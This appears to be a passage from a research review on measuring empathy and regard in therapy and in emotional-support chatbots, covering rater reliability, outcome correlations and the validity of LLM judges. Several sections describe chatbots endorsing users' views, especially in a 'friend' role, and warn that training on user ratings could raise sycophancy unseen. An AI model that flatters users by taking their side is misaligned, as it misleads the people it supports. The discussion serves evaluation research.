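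A longer conversation doesn't make regard easier to rate if the client never says anything to disapprove of. A short conversation with one awkward confession can be more informative than a long, pleasant one. But real clients seldom make such a confession in the two minutes a researcher happens to sample, so observers of therapy usually need more material to rate regard than to rate empathy. Lewin and Berman didn't study regard, but they found that longer segments reliably helped only with ratings of alliance, which may also take time to show.

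Scoring a variation also requires better raters than scoring an average does. The spread in a helper's warmth scores is the sum of two parts:

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{warmth}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2$$

An erratic rater can therefore make a constant helper look conditional. Every helper will look unconditional to a judge that gives every reply a 5, as Gemini did with one model's dialogues in She and colleagues' study. To separate changes in the helper's warmth from inconsistency in the rating, at least two raters have to score each reply independently. If they see the warmth drop at the same point, the drop is probably real.

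### One score for a long conversation

Suppose a chatbot sends the bereaved person twenty replies. Nineteen are attentive, but one changes the subject after the person admits to never having visited their father. Ruth gives the conversation a 4 because nearly all of it was good. Ivan gives it a 2 because the chatbot failed when it mattered most. They might have agreed about each reply, since they disagree only about how to combine them. When a rubric calls for an overall impression, each rater decides how to do that.

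People also give little weight to duration when they judge an experience as a whole. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, found this when they showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. The participants were judging their own feelings about a film, so the result may not apply to people rating a chatbot's empathy. If it does, a chatbot that was cold for ten replies might get much the same score as one that was cold for two.

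A single score for a whole conversation also doesn't show the order of events. A conversation that starts clumsily and ends in real understanding can get the same score of 3 as one that starts well and ends with the person giving up, although a developer would want to fix only the second.

Scoring each reply keeps this information, and the developer can look at the average, the trend and the lowest score separately. The lowest of many noisy scores is partly the result of rating error. If every one of twenty replies deserves a 4 and the rater's typical error is half a point, the lowest score will be about 3.1 on average. Longer conversations will look worse by this measure even when they are equally good. A second rater can distinguish bad replies from rating errors by rescoring the lowest-rated replies without knowing why they were chosen.

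## Whether observers' ratings match the recipient's experience and the outcome

Rogers thought therapy could succeed only if the client perceived the therapist's empathy. Truax and Carkhuff thought this unnecessary, which would make an observer's rating of a taped session a sufficient measure. Langer set out to test these views. If Rogers was right, clients' ratings should predict their improvement better than observers' ratings do.

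Developers also face the question of whether observers' ratings match users' experience and outcomes. Most agreement figures for model judges compare one observer with another, so they don't measure whether people who turn to a chatbot for support feel understood and are better off afterwards, which is what those people want.

### Clients, observers and therapists

Kurtz (1970), in *A Comparison of Different Approaches to the Measurement of Counselor Empathy*, measured the empathy of 31 counsellors at Michigan State University in six ways. Two judges rated tapes on Carkhuff's scale. Clients rated their counsellors on Barrett-Lennard's Relationship Inventory, and the counsellors rated themselves on it. The counsellors also took a multiple-choice test about videotaped counselling and two tests of how well they could predict their clients' self-descriptions. No two of the six measures correlated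 to a statistically significant degree. The strongest correlation, between the clients' and judges' ratings, was .31. A 1972 article by Kurtz and Donald Grummon likewise found little relation between such measures.

Kurtz concluded that the six measures were unrelated, but a sample of 31 pairs is too small to establish that. The 95% interval around the correlation of .31 runs from −.05 to .60. Rating error would also have lowered the correlation. If each judge was as reliable as a single York rater (.32), the judges' average had a reliability of .49. If the clients' scores had a reliability of .85, the highest expected correlation was √(.49 × .85), or .65, about twice the observed .31.

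Rogers's project in Wisconsin, with hospital patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, found closer agreement. Langer quotes correlations between judges' and patients' ratings of .71 early in therapy and .38 at the end. The therapists' ratings of themselves correlated with the judges' ratings at −.53 early on and .02 at the end. Early in therapy, then, therapists who rated themselves as more empathic tended to get lower ratings from the judges.

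Kurtz's judges and clients had used different instruments, which could explain why their ratings disagreed. Langer tested this with 24 clients. One judge filled in the clients' inventory from tapes, and another rated the same interviews on Carkhuff's scale. The clients' scores correlated with the first judge's but not with the second's, and the two judges' scores didn't correlate with each other. Observers may therefore match clients better when both answer the same questions. The evidence is weak, because there was one judge per instrument and both had low reliability.

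People who offer support also seem to be poor judges of how much empathy they express. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people type supportive messages to a chatbot that played someone in trouble. The participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it, and how empathic they considered themselves in general was unrelated to their skill at expressing it, as scored by a model. Independent raters who compared pairs of conversations tended to prefer the ones with higher scores, which supports the model's scoring. But the raters, like the model, were outside observers, and the person in trouble was fictional, so no recipient could report how the messages felt.

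### How much empathy and regard scores overlap

Clients who find a therapist empathic usually also find the therapist warm and genuine. Elliott and colleagues cite Gurman's 1977 review of more than 20 studies, most of which used Barrett-Lennard's inventory. On average, empathy scores correlated .62 with genuineness, .53 with positive regard and .28 with unconditionality. Rating error also lowers these figures. If every scale had a reliability of .80, the underlying correlations would be .66 for regard (.53/.80) and .35 for unconditionality (.28/.80).

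Other data show even more overlap. Factor analysis looks for the few dimensions that explain why scores rise and fall together. Elliott and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Blatt and colleagues in which the scales mostly reflected a single factor, with loadings of .93 for empathy, .92 for genuineness and .87 for regard. If the scales were related only through that factor, empathy and regard correlated at about .93 × .87, or .81. But several analyses of individual questions, rather than scale totals, have found a separate empathy factor.

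A halo effect would produce this overlap, and so would the real connection that Rogers saw between understanding people and valuing them. Clients' ratings can't separate the two explanations, because each client is the only person who can give them. Observers' ratings can, if one rater scores empathy and a different rater scores regard. Suppose that one rater's reliability is .40 for each quality and that the qualities truly correlate at .60. The scores from two different raters should then correlate at

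$$.60 \times \sqrt{.40 \times .40} = .24$$

Without a halo effect, one rater's own two scores should also correlate at .24. If they correlate at .53, the excess comes from that rater's general impression of the helper. This comparison would still not detect a preference that all the raters share, such as a liking for gentle voices.

Gurman's figures suggest that a developer who wants a separate score for regard should ask about its unconditionality, which overlaps with empathy much less than warmth does. However, the correlation of .28 between unconditionality and empathy may be low because the unconditionality scale is unreliable, since an unreliable scale tends to correlate weakly with other measures.

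### Empathy and improvement in therapy

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Empathy correlated .28 with outcome (95% interval .23 to .33). At that correlation, if we pick two clients at random, the one whose therapist scored higher for empathy will have the better outcome about 59% of the time. Their 2011 version, with 59 samples and 3,599 clients, found a correlation of .31. Results varied considerably between studies in both versions.

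The 2011 version breaks the figure down by the source of the empathy score.

| Source of the empathy score | Correlation with outcome | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Client | .32 | 38 |
| Observer | .25 | 27 |
| Therapist | .20 | 11 |
| Accuracy test | .08 | 5 |

The difference between clients and observers was not statistically significant. In the 2018 update, all three kinds of rating again predicted outcome better than accuracy tests did. Clients' ratings predicted it best, according to Mad in America, a website that reports critically on psychiatry.

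This gives some support to Rogers's side of the dispute, but a client who is fond of a therapist may well report both more understanding and more progress, regardless of how empathic the therapist was. In Kurtz's data, clients' ratings correlated .83 with how warmly they felt about their counsellors. Fondness can't easily explain all of Kurtz's results, because clients' ratings also accounted for 44% of the variance in improvement as assessed by judges, who used a personality test from before and after counselling. In Langer's study, clients' ratings were related to three of the six measures of outcome and observers' ratings to none. Both studies were small, and Kurtz notes that several others had found observers' ratings to be the best predictor.

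Accuracy tests predicted outcomes least well. The therapist typically guessed how the client would fill in a list of symptoms or a personality scale, and the researcher measured how close the guesses were. This tests knowledge of a person in general more than the ability to follow what someone is saying now, and the finding rests on only five analyses. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about language models, which do well on such tests. *Reading between the lines* (2026) found that they match or exceed people's accuracy in judging emotions from text. The therapy evidence suggests that a developer can learn little from that accuracy alone about whether a model's replies help anyone.

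Techniques that raters can count reliably may predict the outcome of therapy no better. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the presence of reflections and the success of therapy. It attributes the difference between good and bad reflections to their timing, their delivery and how the therapist adjusts them.

*Psychotherapy Relationships That Work III* (Norcross and Lambert, 2018) introduces 16 articles on the therapy relationship, including the 2018 review of empathy, for a task force of the American Psychological Association. The companion meta-analysis of positive regard also found that outcomes improve as therapists show warmth and high regard more consistently, according to the summary in ISSUP's *Effectiveness Bank Analysis* (2018). It is less clear how much regard adds to empathy as a predictor of outcome.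 If each correlated .28 with outcome and .53 with the other, empathy alone would account for 7.8% of the variance in outcomes and the two together for 10.2%.

None of these correlations shows that empathy causes improvement. Therapists may find it easier to be empathic with clients who were going to recover anyway, and Elliott and colleagues cite early research in which empathy was higher with less disturbed clients. They also describe two studies that bear on the direction of cause. In a programme for problem drinkers, supervisors' ratings of therapists' empathy correlated .82 with outcome. The supervisors had not seen the outcome data, but they may have heard from the therapists how treatment was going. Anderson and colleagues tested therapists before treatment by having them respond to videotapes of difficult clients, and the scores predicted how the therapists' later clients did. This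 is close to testing a chatbot on a fixed set of messages, though the scores also covered social skills other than empathy.

### Why an unreliable score can still predict

One York rater had a reliability of only .32, yet scores of that kind can predict outcome. Random rating errors have nothing to do with whether a client improves, so they weaken the correlation without removing it:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of rating} \times \text{reliability of outcome}}$$

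Suppose that empathy and outcome truly correlate at .35 and that the outcome measure has a reliability of .80. If four York raters' scores were averaged, giving a reliability of .65, the observed correlation would be .25, the same as the pooled figure for observers. With one rater it would be .18. The 2018 samples averaged about 75 clients. A study of that size would find a statistically significant link 58% of the time with four raters and about a third of the time with one. We should therefore expect conflicting results even if every study measures the same real effect.

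Differences in reliability may also partly explain why clients' ratings correlate more strongly with outcome than observers' ratings do. If observers' ratings had a reliability of .65 and clients' ratings .85, correcting for rating error would raise the observers' correlation from .25 to .31 and the clients' from .32 to .35.

A narrow range of scores, known as range restriction, further weakens the measured link between empathy and outcome. Elliott and colleagues mention a large 1973 study in which most therapists scored below the level thought necessary to help anyone, and empathy did not predict outcome. A study of chatbots whose replies are all fairly good could miss a real effect for the same reason.

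The formula assumes that rating errors are unrelated to outcome. If a rater knows that a client has recovered and scores the therapist more generously, the error raises the correlation.

### The people who shared their troubles

For text, the closest comparison with recipients comes from one of the four collections that Kumar and colleagues used, in which people described a difficult situation, read a stranger's written reply and rated how it made them feel. On six of the nine questions in the Perceived Empathy rubric, crowdworkers' ratings were closer to the recipients' than experts' ratings were. The median weighted kappa was .33 for crowdworkers and .11 for experts.

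Kumar and colleagues suspect that ratings are inflated. Recipients and crowdworkers may both rate generously because it seems rude to criticise someone who tried to help. The two groups' scores would then be similar even without a shared judgement of what makes a reply good.

How large would the inflation have to be? Quadratic weighted kappa can also be written in terms of the two raters' averages $m$, their standard deviations $s$ and their correlation $r$:

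$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

Suppose crowdworkers' and experts' ratings each correlate .33 with the recipients' ratings, all three groups have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and crowdworkers give the same average score as recipients. Kappa for the crowdworkers is then .33. Inflation alone would lower the experts' kappa to .11 only if their average score were three points below the recipients' on a seven-point scale. A two-point gap would lower it to .17. So inflation can explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it unless the experts were very severe. Reporting ordinary correlations next to the kappas would show whether inflation explains the difference, because a correlation ignores the gap in averages.

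The rubric item is how far reading the reply "would make the discloser feel understood", so experts were asked to predict the recipient's experience, and .11 is a poor result for that task. The rival explanation is that experts judge what a reply expresses against a standard from communication research, while recipients may give credit for good intentions. That would be a fair defence if experts had been asked to rate the reply itself, but an expert who applies a professional standard here has not answered the question.

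With only 50 conversations, the 95% interval for agreement with recipients is roughly .06 to .56 for crowdworkers and −.17 to .38 for experts, so experts may be no worse at predicting recipients' feelings. The crowdworkers' agreement, .33, is also weak. The model's kappa with the experts on questions of this kind was between .45 and .63, so its ratings could be close to the experts' and still be a poor guide to how recipients felt.

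### When comfort comes with agreement

Recipients' ratings have a weakness of their own, because people like replies that take their side. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tried to measure this separately from comfort. They scored replies on nine behaviours, each first as present or absent and then, if present, from 1 to 4 for strength. Factor analysis sorted the nine into three groups:

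- *Soothe*: the reply treats feelings as understandable, calms them or affirms the person's worth.
- *Reframe*: the reply offers another way to see the situation, explains the person's reaction or gently questions their moral view.
- *Endorse*: the reply agrees with the person's account of what caused the trouble or who is to blame, or heightens the emotion.

In the earlier example of the parent who reads a daughter's messages, one reply began "You're clearly a loving parent, and you're right to keep an eye on her." This soothes the parent and then endorses the monitoring. Across 8,930 replies, Endorse was almost unrelated to Soothe (.04) and Reframe (−.10), so a warm reply may or may not take the person's side.

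GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies. The table shows the change in score, in standard deviations, from the replies written with no special instruction.

| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
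|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

In the role of a friend, the model agreed more often with the person's interpretation of events and, to a lesser extent, with their moral judgement of others. It did not use more heated language. The model also endorsed more when people vented than when they asked for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations.

Chi and colleagues checked the judges by having two raters from a university counselling programme score 60 of the replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. About three lay raters, from a group of 94 American adults, also scored each reply. The figures below are weighted kappas, except for the second row, which is an estimate of how well another equally good expert would match the two experts' average, treating kappa as a correlation.

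| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two experts (95% interval) | .80 (.58 to .90) | .69 (.39 to .85) | .40 (.04 to .64) |
| Another expert and the experts' average, expected | .84 | .75 | .48 |
| Qwen and the experts' average | .67 | .71 | .63 |
| Claude and the experts' average | .72 | .65 | .65 |
| Lay average and the experts' average | .53 | .51 | .41 |

The judges do worse than another expert would on Soothe, almost as well on Reframe and apparently better on Endorse. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from the Endorse result that the judges outperform experts. The expert kappa for Endorse is so uncertain that the agreement expected from another expert could be anywhere from below .20 to about .70. The researchers also chose the replies to cover the whole range of Qwen's Endorse scores, which makes agreement easier than it would be on an ordinary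 batch.

Their main claim is that lay raters often miss endorsement. In the 30 cases where both experts marked one of the Endorse behaviours as present, a majority of lay raters noticed it in only 18 (60%). A single lay rater's reliability was .08 for Endorse, compared with .29 for Soothe and .27 for Reframe.

Lay raters caught 86% of the Soothe behaviours but correctly recognised their absence only 59% of the time. For Reframe the figures were 67% and 80%, and for Endorse 60% and 86%. Each pair adds up to between 145 and 147, compared with 100 for guessing, so lay raters as a group distinguished presence from absence about equally well for all three. They were more reluctant to identify Endorse than the other two, and clearer examples in the rubric might change that.

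Lay raters also found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Chi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that preference ratings miss the difference in endorsement. But in the full set of replies, the friend and therapist replies differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations on Endorse. Even if helpfulness ratings rose by half a standard deviation for every standard deviation of Endorse, the two averages would differ by only about 0.15 standard deviations. The observed difference of 0.10 points, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, does not rule out a difference of that size. Comparing each reply's Endorse score with its own helpfulness rating would be a stronger test.

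Despite the title, the lay raters read replies to other people's posts and were not users themselves, so the study can't show whether someone in distress would notice that a chatbot was taking their side. Chi and colleagues also did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they accept that it is sometimes right, such as when someone really has been treated unfairly.

### Whose judgement a model judge should learn

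Elliott and colleagues recommend that therapists regularly ask clients how understood they feel and give those answers priority. A developer who agreed would train a judge to predict how people rate replies to their own messages. Such a judge could never be very accurate, because two people can send the same message and feel differently about the same answer. Each conversation would also have only one possible rater, so the developer could not calculate inter-rater reliability and would need many conversations to average out individual moods. The larger danger is sycophancy. A chatbot trained on the judge's scores could take the user's side more often while its average score for making users feel understood went up.

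A judge trained on experts' scores can mark down such a reply even if the user enjoyed it, and other experts can check its decisions against the rubric. But the judge would also learn the experts' disagreements, which matter most on Endorse, where even the average of two experts' scores has a reliability of only about .57. If the .11 from Kumar and colleagues' comparison holds up in a larger sample, the judge might also give high scores to replies that leave people feeling unheard.

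Outcome seems the fairest standard because it doesn't depend on taste or theory, but it is the hardest to train on. Empathy accounts for about 8% of the variance in therapy outcomes, so we can infer very little about the replies a person received from whether that person improved. A judge trained on such data might learn to recognise people with milder troubles, who tend to recover whatever reply they get. To prevent this, the developer would have to randomly assign people different styles of reply and follow those people for weeks.

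These standards suit different purposes. Experts are the best available source of labels for specific behaviours, such as endorsement or unsolicited advice. Recipients can show whether a judge's score for understanding is related to feeling understood. Outcome studies can show which behaviours are worth scoring, without having to supply a label for every reply. Chi and colleagues propose a similar division between users' ratings, expert-defined behaviours and model judges that monitor those behaviours at scale. This division works only if the developer keeps the scores separate, because a rise in users' ratings could hide a rise in endorsement in a combined score.

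## Attempts to raise agreement or to manage without it

If a rubric required Ruth and Ivan only to count the questions in each reply to the bereaved person, they would agree at once that the sympathetic reply has none and the questioning reply has one. They could still disagree about empathy, which the rubric wouldn't measure. Counting behaviours is the most direct way to raise agreement, but the agreement figures don't show what the count leaves out. Other researchers have kept the question about empathy and changed who or what answers it, tried to manage without human ratings, or stopped treating disagreement as an error.

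### Counting what the helper does

Janssen and colleagues used categories from motivational interviewing to code counsellors' messages in a suicide-prevention helpline's chats. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, which reuses their data, reports a version of Krippendorff's alpha of at least .90 for open questions, closed questions and reflections, and .82 for the share of responses that fitted the method. Among measures of overall empathy, only the Therapist Empathy Scale does as well. Coding about 12,100 messages took more than four months. The trial's own report, *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, adds that alpha applies to the summary scores used in the analysis, not to each code. A rare or subtle code could therefore have been much less reliable without lowering these figures.

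Agreement drops again when the coder has to interpret the behaviour. Kumar and colleagues' question about paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding required experts to judge whether the paraphrase showed understanding. The experts' median kappa on that question was only .43, compared with .69 for encouraging the person to say more.

Communication researchers have long used a scheme that falls between counting and rating by overall impression. Coders rate the verbal person-centredness of what a supporter says on nine levels, often grouped into low, moderate and high. At the low levels, the supporter denies or criticises the other person's feelings. At the moderate levels, the supporter acknowledges the feelings without going into them, and at the high levels, the supporter names them and helps the person explore them. "You should be over it by now" would be low, the sympathetic reply somewhere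 in the middle, and the questioning reply high.

Kumar and colleagues cite an alpha of .73 from *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation and outcomes*, by Erina MacGeorge and colleagues, in which trained coders judged 15-minute conversations in this way. Kumar and colleagues' own three experts, who had practised little together, had a median alpha of .55 across the study's 21 questions. Some of the .18 difference must come from the training and the choice of conversations, so the scheme itself probably adds less than that.

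MacGeorge, Branch and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Person Centeredness in Interaction*, tested whether coders could work out a supporter's overall level of person-centredness from smaller pieces of what they said. They recorded 320 pairs of friends discussing a problem that one of them had. One team of coders judged the supporter's overall person-centredness. A separate team coded each thought the supporter expressed for its topic, its function and the kind of experience it dealt with. Particular combinations of the three predicted the overall level. This is good evidence that small behaviours can convey person-centredness. Because the teams were separate, a halo effect within a single rater can't explain the result. However, the finding supports counting combinations, such as questions about the friend's feelings, rather than all questions.

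In *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations*, the listeners in 223 conversations had learned to give low, moderate or highly person-centred comfort. Coders then rated every utterance. Only 24% of the turns in the highly person-centred conversations were rated highly person-centred. Even a very supportive conversation apparently consists mostly of ordinary remarks, so a developer who set a target of 80% would be asking for more than trained listeners do. The turn-by-turn codes and the ratings of whole conversations also predicted outcomes differently, which suggests they don't measure quite the same thing, although a difference in reliability could have a similar effect.

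Chi and colleagues combined the two approaches by asking raters first whether a behaviour was present and then how strong it was. This let them distinguish raters who missed a behaviour from those who thought it was mild. They also hoped to avoid weighted kappa's instability for rare behaviours. Rare behaviours still provide few examples, though, so yes-or-no estimates can be imprecise. Lay raters noticed 60% of endorsements, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%.

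Counts are safest when used to measure only what is counted. A developer who wants a model to give less unsolicited advice can count how often it does so and get reliable figures. Calling that count an empathy score requires separate evidence that it tracks empathy in those replies. The near-zero link between therapists' reflections and clients' progress is a reason not to assume that it does.

### Changing the judge

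Rewriting a model judge's prompt takes far less time than months of coding, but the gains are uneven. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets, covering tasks from translation to toxicity. Neither adding scored examples, nor asking the model to reason step by step, nor rewording the instructions brought a systematic improvement. The models are now old and most of the tasks are unlike counselling, so the result is only a reason not to assume that a new prompt will help.

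A test with newer models gave a similar result for step-by-step reasoning. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide whether replies in medical conversations met criteria written by physicians. The benchmark's official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, gave an average F1 against the physicians .062 lower than the plain guideline did (95% interval .035 to .088). The prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the drop. Han and Kim also cite work by Huynh and colleagues on essay scoring and instruction following, where representative examples and a separate request for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics hurt.

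Clearer definitions seem to have helped with material closer to empathy. Simply Psychology's *Can AI Decode How We Soothe Others?* describes research in which ChatGPT sorted stories about comforting people by the strategy used. At first it confused cheering someone up with changing the subject. After the researchers sharpened the contrasts between categories and gave it smaller batches, its agreement with human coders passed 90% in some cases. They then tested the refined prompts on 2,090 new stories and found similar accuracy. This test matters because a prompt adjusted to one set of stories may work well only on that set. However, the percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, and naming a strategy is easier than judging how well someone used it.

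Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, would let a judge learn from thousands of expert scores instead of the few that fit in a prompt. Published work on empathy has come close to doing this. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, used essays that people had written about distressing news articles. The writers had rated how sympathetic, moved, compassionate, tender, warm and soft-hearted they felt. A large language model rated the essays on the same six feelings, and the researchers replaced the writer's score with the model's where the two differed by more than a set amount. They then trained a small model on the corrected scores. Its predictions correlated at up to .648 with other writers' uncorrected scores and were significantly more accurate than those of a model trained on the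 original scores.

Careless answers are common in online studies, and the improvement on untouched scores suggests that the corrections removed some of them, although it is odd to correct people's reports of their own feelings. However, the study measures what a writer felt about a news story, not what a helper expressed to someone in trouble. No published study seems to compare scored examples, step-by-step prompts, fine-tuning and panels on a single counselling rubric.

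A developer can also try several judges and keep the one that agrees best with human ratings. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* chose its empathy judge from five candidates this way. The method is sensible, but the winner's measured agreement will be somewhat too high, so the developer needs to test that judge again on new replies. For example, if five judges each have a true correlation of .50 with human ratings and their errors are unrelated, the best of the five will appear to reach about .59 on average in a test on 100 replies.

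Averaging the scores of a panel of judges helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. The formula that reduced Truax's 50 segments to about eight independent ones also works for judges, though the two tests described here were not about empathy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models correlated at .39 on average, so the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

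If the errors of model judges correlate at .39, averaging two judges leaves 70% of a single judge's error variance, averaging three leaves 59%, and averaging nine leaves 46%. Even an unlimited number of judges would leave 39%. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to stop at about three models and spend the rest on human ratings.

### A standard without human raters

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Cylingo want to validate a rubric for emotional support without human ratings. They argue that people agree too poorly on such conversations to provide a standard, with correlations that level off near .45, and that agreement among different model families can partly substitute for human ratings.

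In one study, 49 models each held short conversations with GPT-5.5, which played someone lonely, grieving or in other trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each conversation twice on several ten-point scales, and four models from other families also scored 297 of them. About 17,800 scored conversations cost roughly $541, or three cents each.

The rubric began as nine handwritten scales, including "advice restraint", which is whether the model holds back advice that nobody asked for. Huang and colleagues dropped two redundant scales. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, then proposed new ones, and a program accepted a change only if it raised the product

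$$F = \text{discrimination} \times \text{reliability} \times \text{transfer} \times \text{orthogonality}$$

These factors measure how well the rubric separates models, how stable its scores are, whether it works on new scenarios, and how little its scales overlap. Because the factors are multiplied together, a proposal can't succeed by raising one and ruining another. The rubric grew to 11 scales before the program stopped finding improvements. But none of the four factors refers to empathy. A scale for reply length could do well on all of them, since models differ consistently in length, in both old and new scenarios, and length need not overlap with the other scales. Only the wording of the scales and how the judges read it connect the scores to emotional support.

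Huang and colleagues offer three "certificates" in place of human validation: judges from different model families agree on how the models rank, the main findings recur with judges other than Claude, and the rubric reproduces a known order of capability even with judges up to 17 months older. They acknowledge that the first two are not fully independent because both use the same five judges.

The extra judges were useful because they showed that the size of a change depended heavily on the judge, although its direction stayed the same. By Claude's scores, GPT-5 was 2.44 points worse than GPT-4.1 at advice restraint, although the average over all nine original scales fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not advise raised its score by 3.46 points according to Claude, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 according to two judges from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated itself 1.42 points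 above its predecessor, but the other judges put the gain at 1.00 and 0.38.

On a scale for how severely a model contradicted itself, Claude scored 222 conversations at 8 or more, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those below 3. The two judges almost certainly read the scale in opposite directions, because the prompt didn't make clear whether a 10 meant severe contradiction or none. Rerunning a single judge would never have exposed the mistake. Across the scales, the noise was 0.095 between two runs of Claude and 1.439 between different judges, so repeating a judge does almost nothing to reduce the largest source of error.

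Huang and colleagues also rewrote part of the rubric so that judges could count things. The spread among strong judges fell by 85%, and 19 of 20 scores became identical, while a small, weak model hardly improved. They conclude that disagreement comes from a fault in the rubric if counting removes it, and from the weaker judge's limits if only a strong judge can resolve it. But twenty scores is a small sample, and the judges may instead have disagreed about what good support is, which the new rubric may no longer have required them to decide. Counts can also differ widely from judgements. In the same study, the share of turns in which a model gave unsolicited advice, measured crudely from its words, correlated at only −.34 with Claude's score for advice restraint. That is the score the count most resembles, yet the count accounts for only about 12% of its variation.

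### Do people really level off at .45?

Huang and colleagues claim that people agree poorly even with 100 ratings per item, citing a survey of research on learning from disagreement and two studies of language inference, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. They give no separate reference in the main text for the figure of .45. That figure isn't a general limit for emotional support, since the two experts in Chi and colleagues' study reached a weighted kappa of .80 for soothing, and trained coders of person-centredness reached .73.

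Even if .45 were right for two individuals, the average of a group's ratings would be more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such people has a reliability of .80, and the average of ten has .89. Huang and colleagues report .47 to .63 for their individual model judges and .84 for all five together, and describe this as at or above the human ceiling. But the .84 should be compared with the .80 for five people, which leaves the models almost no advantage.

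The researchers' own check against human data used ESConv, a collection of real conversations between people seeking and giving emotional support. On 74 of these conversations, Claude's scores correlated with those of three other judges at .75 to .85. For about 65 conversations, the researchers also compared the judges' scores with the supporters' ratings of their own relevance, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation was .40 by one measure and .15 by another.

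The .40 comes from a shortcut formula for Spearman's rank correlation, in which $d$ is the difference between a conversation's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The formula assumes no ties, but supporters' ratings bunched near the top of the scale. If every supporter had answered 5, all the conversations would share the middle rank, $\sum d^2$ would be $n(n^2-1)/12$, and the formula would give .50. Ratings with no information would then appear to agree with any judge better than the real ratings did. The .15 is Kendall's tau, which compares conversations two at a time and allows for ties. It is the figure to rely on, but with so few conversations it could easily be due to chance.

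Neither figure shows whether the judges are right, because helpers are poor judges of their own empathy and the supporters weren't rating empathy. Huang and colleagues say the certificates don't replace human ratings on the same rubric. They suggest a pilot with at least 30 conversations and three raters, one with mental-health training. Thirty conversations may be too few, because an observed correlation of .45 would have a 95% interval from .11 to .70.

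### When judges agree more than people do

Model families are trained on overlapping text with similar methods, so they may agree because they share conventions. Chi and colleagues' study and *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) both report weighted kappa between two model judges and between trained people on the same replies, so the two levels of agreement can be compared directly. In *Rolling With Resistance*, three coders with two years of counselling training scored 96 items from motivational interviewing for "goal persistence", or how far the counsellor keeps to the session's goal.

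| Quality | Between two model judges | Between trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | .76 | .80 |
| Reframe | .78 | .69 |
| Endorse | .75 | .40 |
| Goal persistence | .73 | .13 |

Agreement among people ranges from high to almost none, while agreement among the model judges hardly changes. Kumar and colleagues found a smaller contrast across their 21 questions, where alpha ran from .29 to .78 among experts and from .51 to .75 among three models. A developer who looked only at the judges' agreement would not learn that trained people disagree about endorsement and goal persistence.

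The model judges might still be right, since people get tired and misread instructions, and a model may apply the same rubric more consistently. Chi and colleagues' judges agreed fairly well with the average of the two experts on the Endorse scale. This supports the view for that scale, but checking it required human scores.

Han and Kim tested more directly whether greater agreement among judges brings their ratings closer to people's. They broke each rubric into small criteria and found the ones on which their five judges disagreed most. A model then rewrote only those criteria, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria chosen at random. For news summaries, the rewriting raised alpha among the judges by .069, from about .58 to .65, and rewriting the random criteria accounted for almost none of this gain. Agreement with expert raters changed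 by −.007 (interval −.037 to .021). For medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement Han and Kim had set in advance.

The method is cheap, since the whole evaluation took about 130,000 requests and cost $237. It made the judges apply the rubric more like one another, but no more like the experts. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the random ones, though each difference could be due to chance. None of this material was emotional support, but there is little reason to expect the method to work better where the experts themselves disagree more.

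Agreement between models and people doesn't prove that their ratings are correct. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that the two may agree because they share the same biases. Both might, for example, favour warm, well-organised replies. Agreement among model families is still useful for finding badly worded scales and results that depend on one judge, but it can't replace a human standard, because a bias shared by all the families would also increase their agreement.

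### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers doubt that a single correct score exists. Huang and colleagues cite Barbara Plank's argument that a majority vote hides differences between raters without resolving them. Suppose five people score one reply 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3.4, but the first reply delights some readers and offends others, while the second leaves everyone mildly satisfied. A developer would want to know about this difference, and could see it in the distribution of scores.

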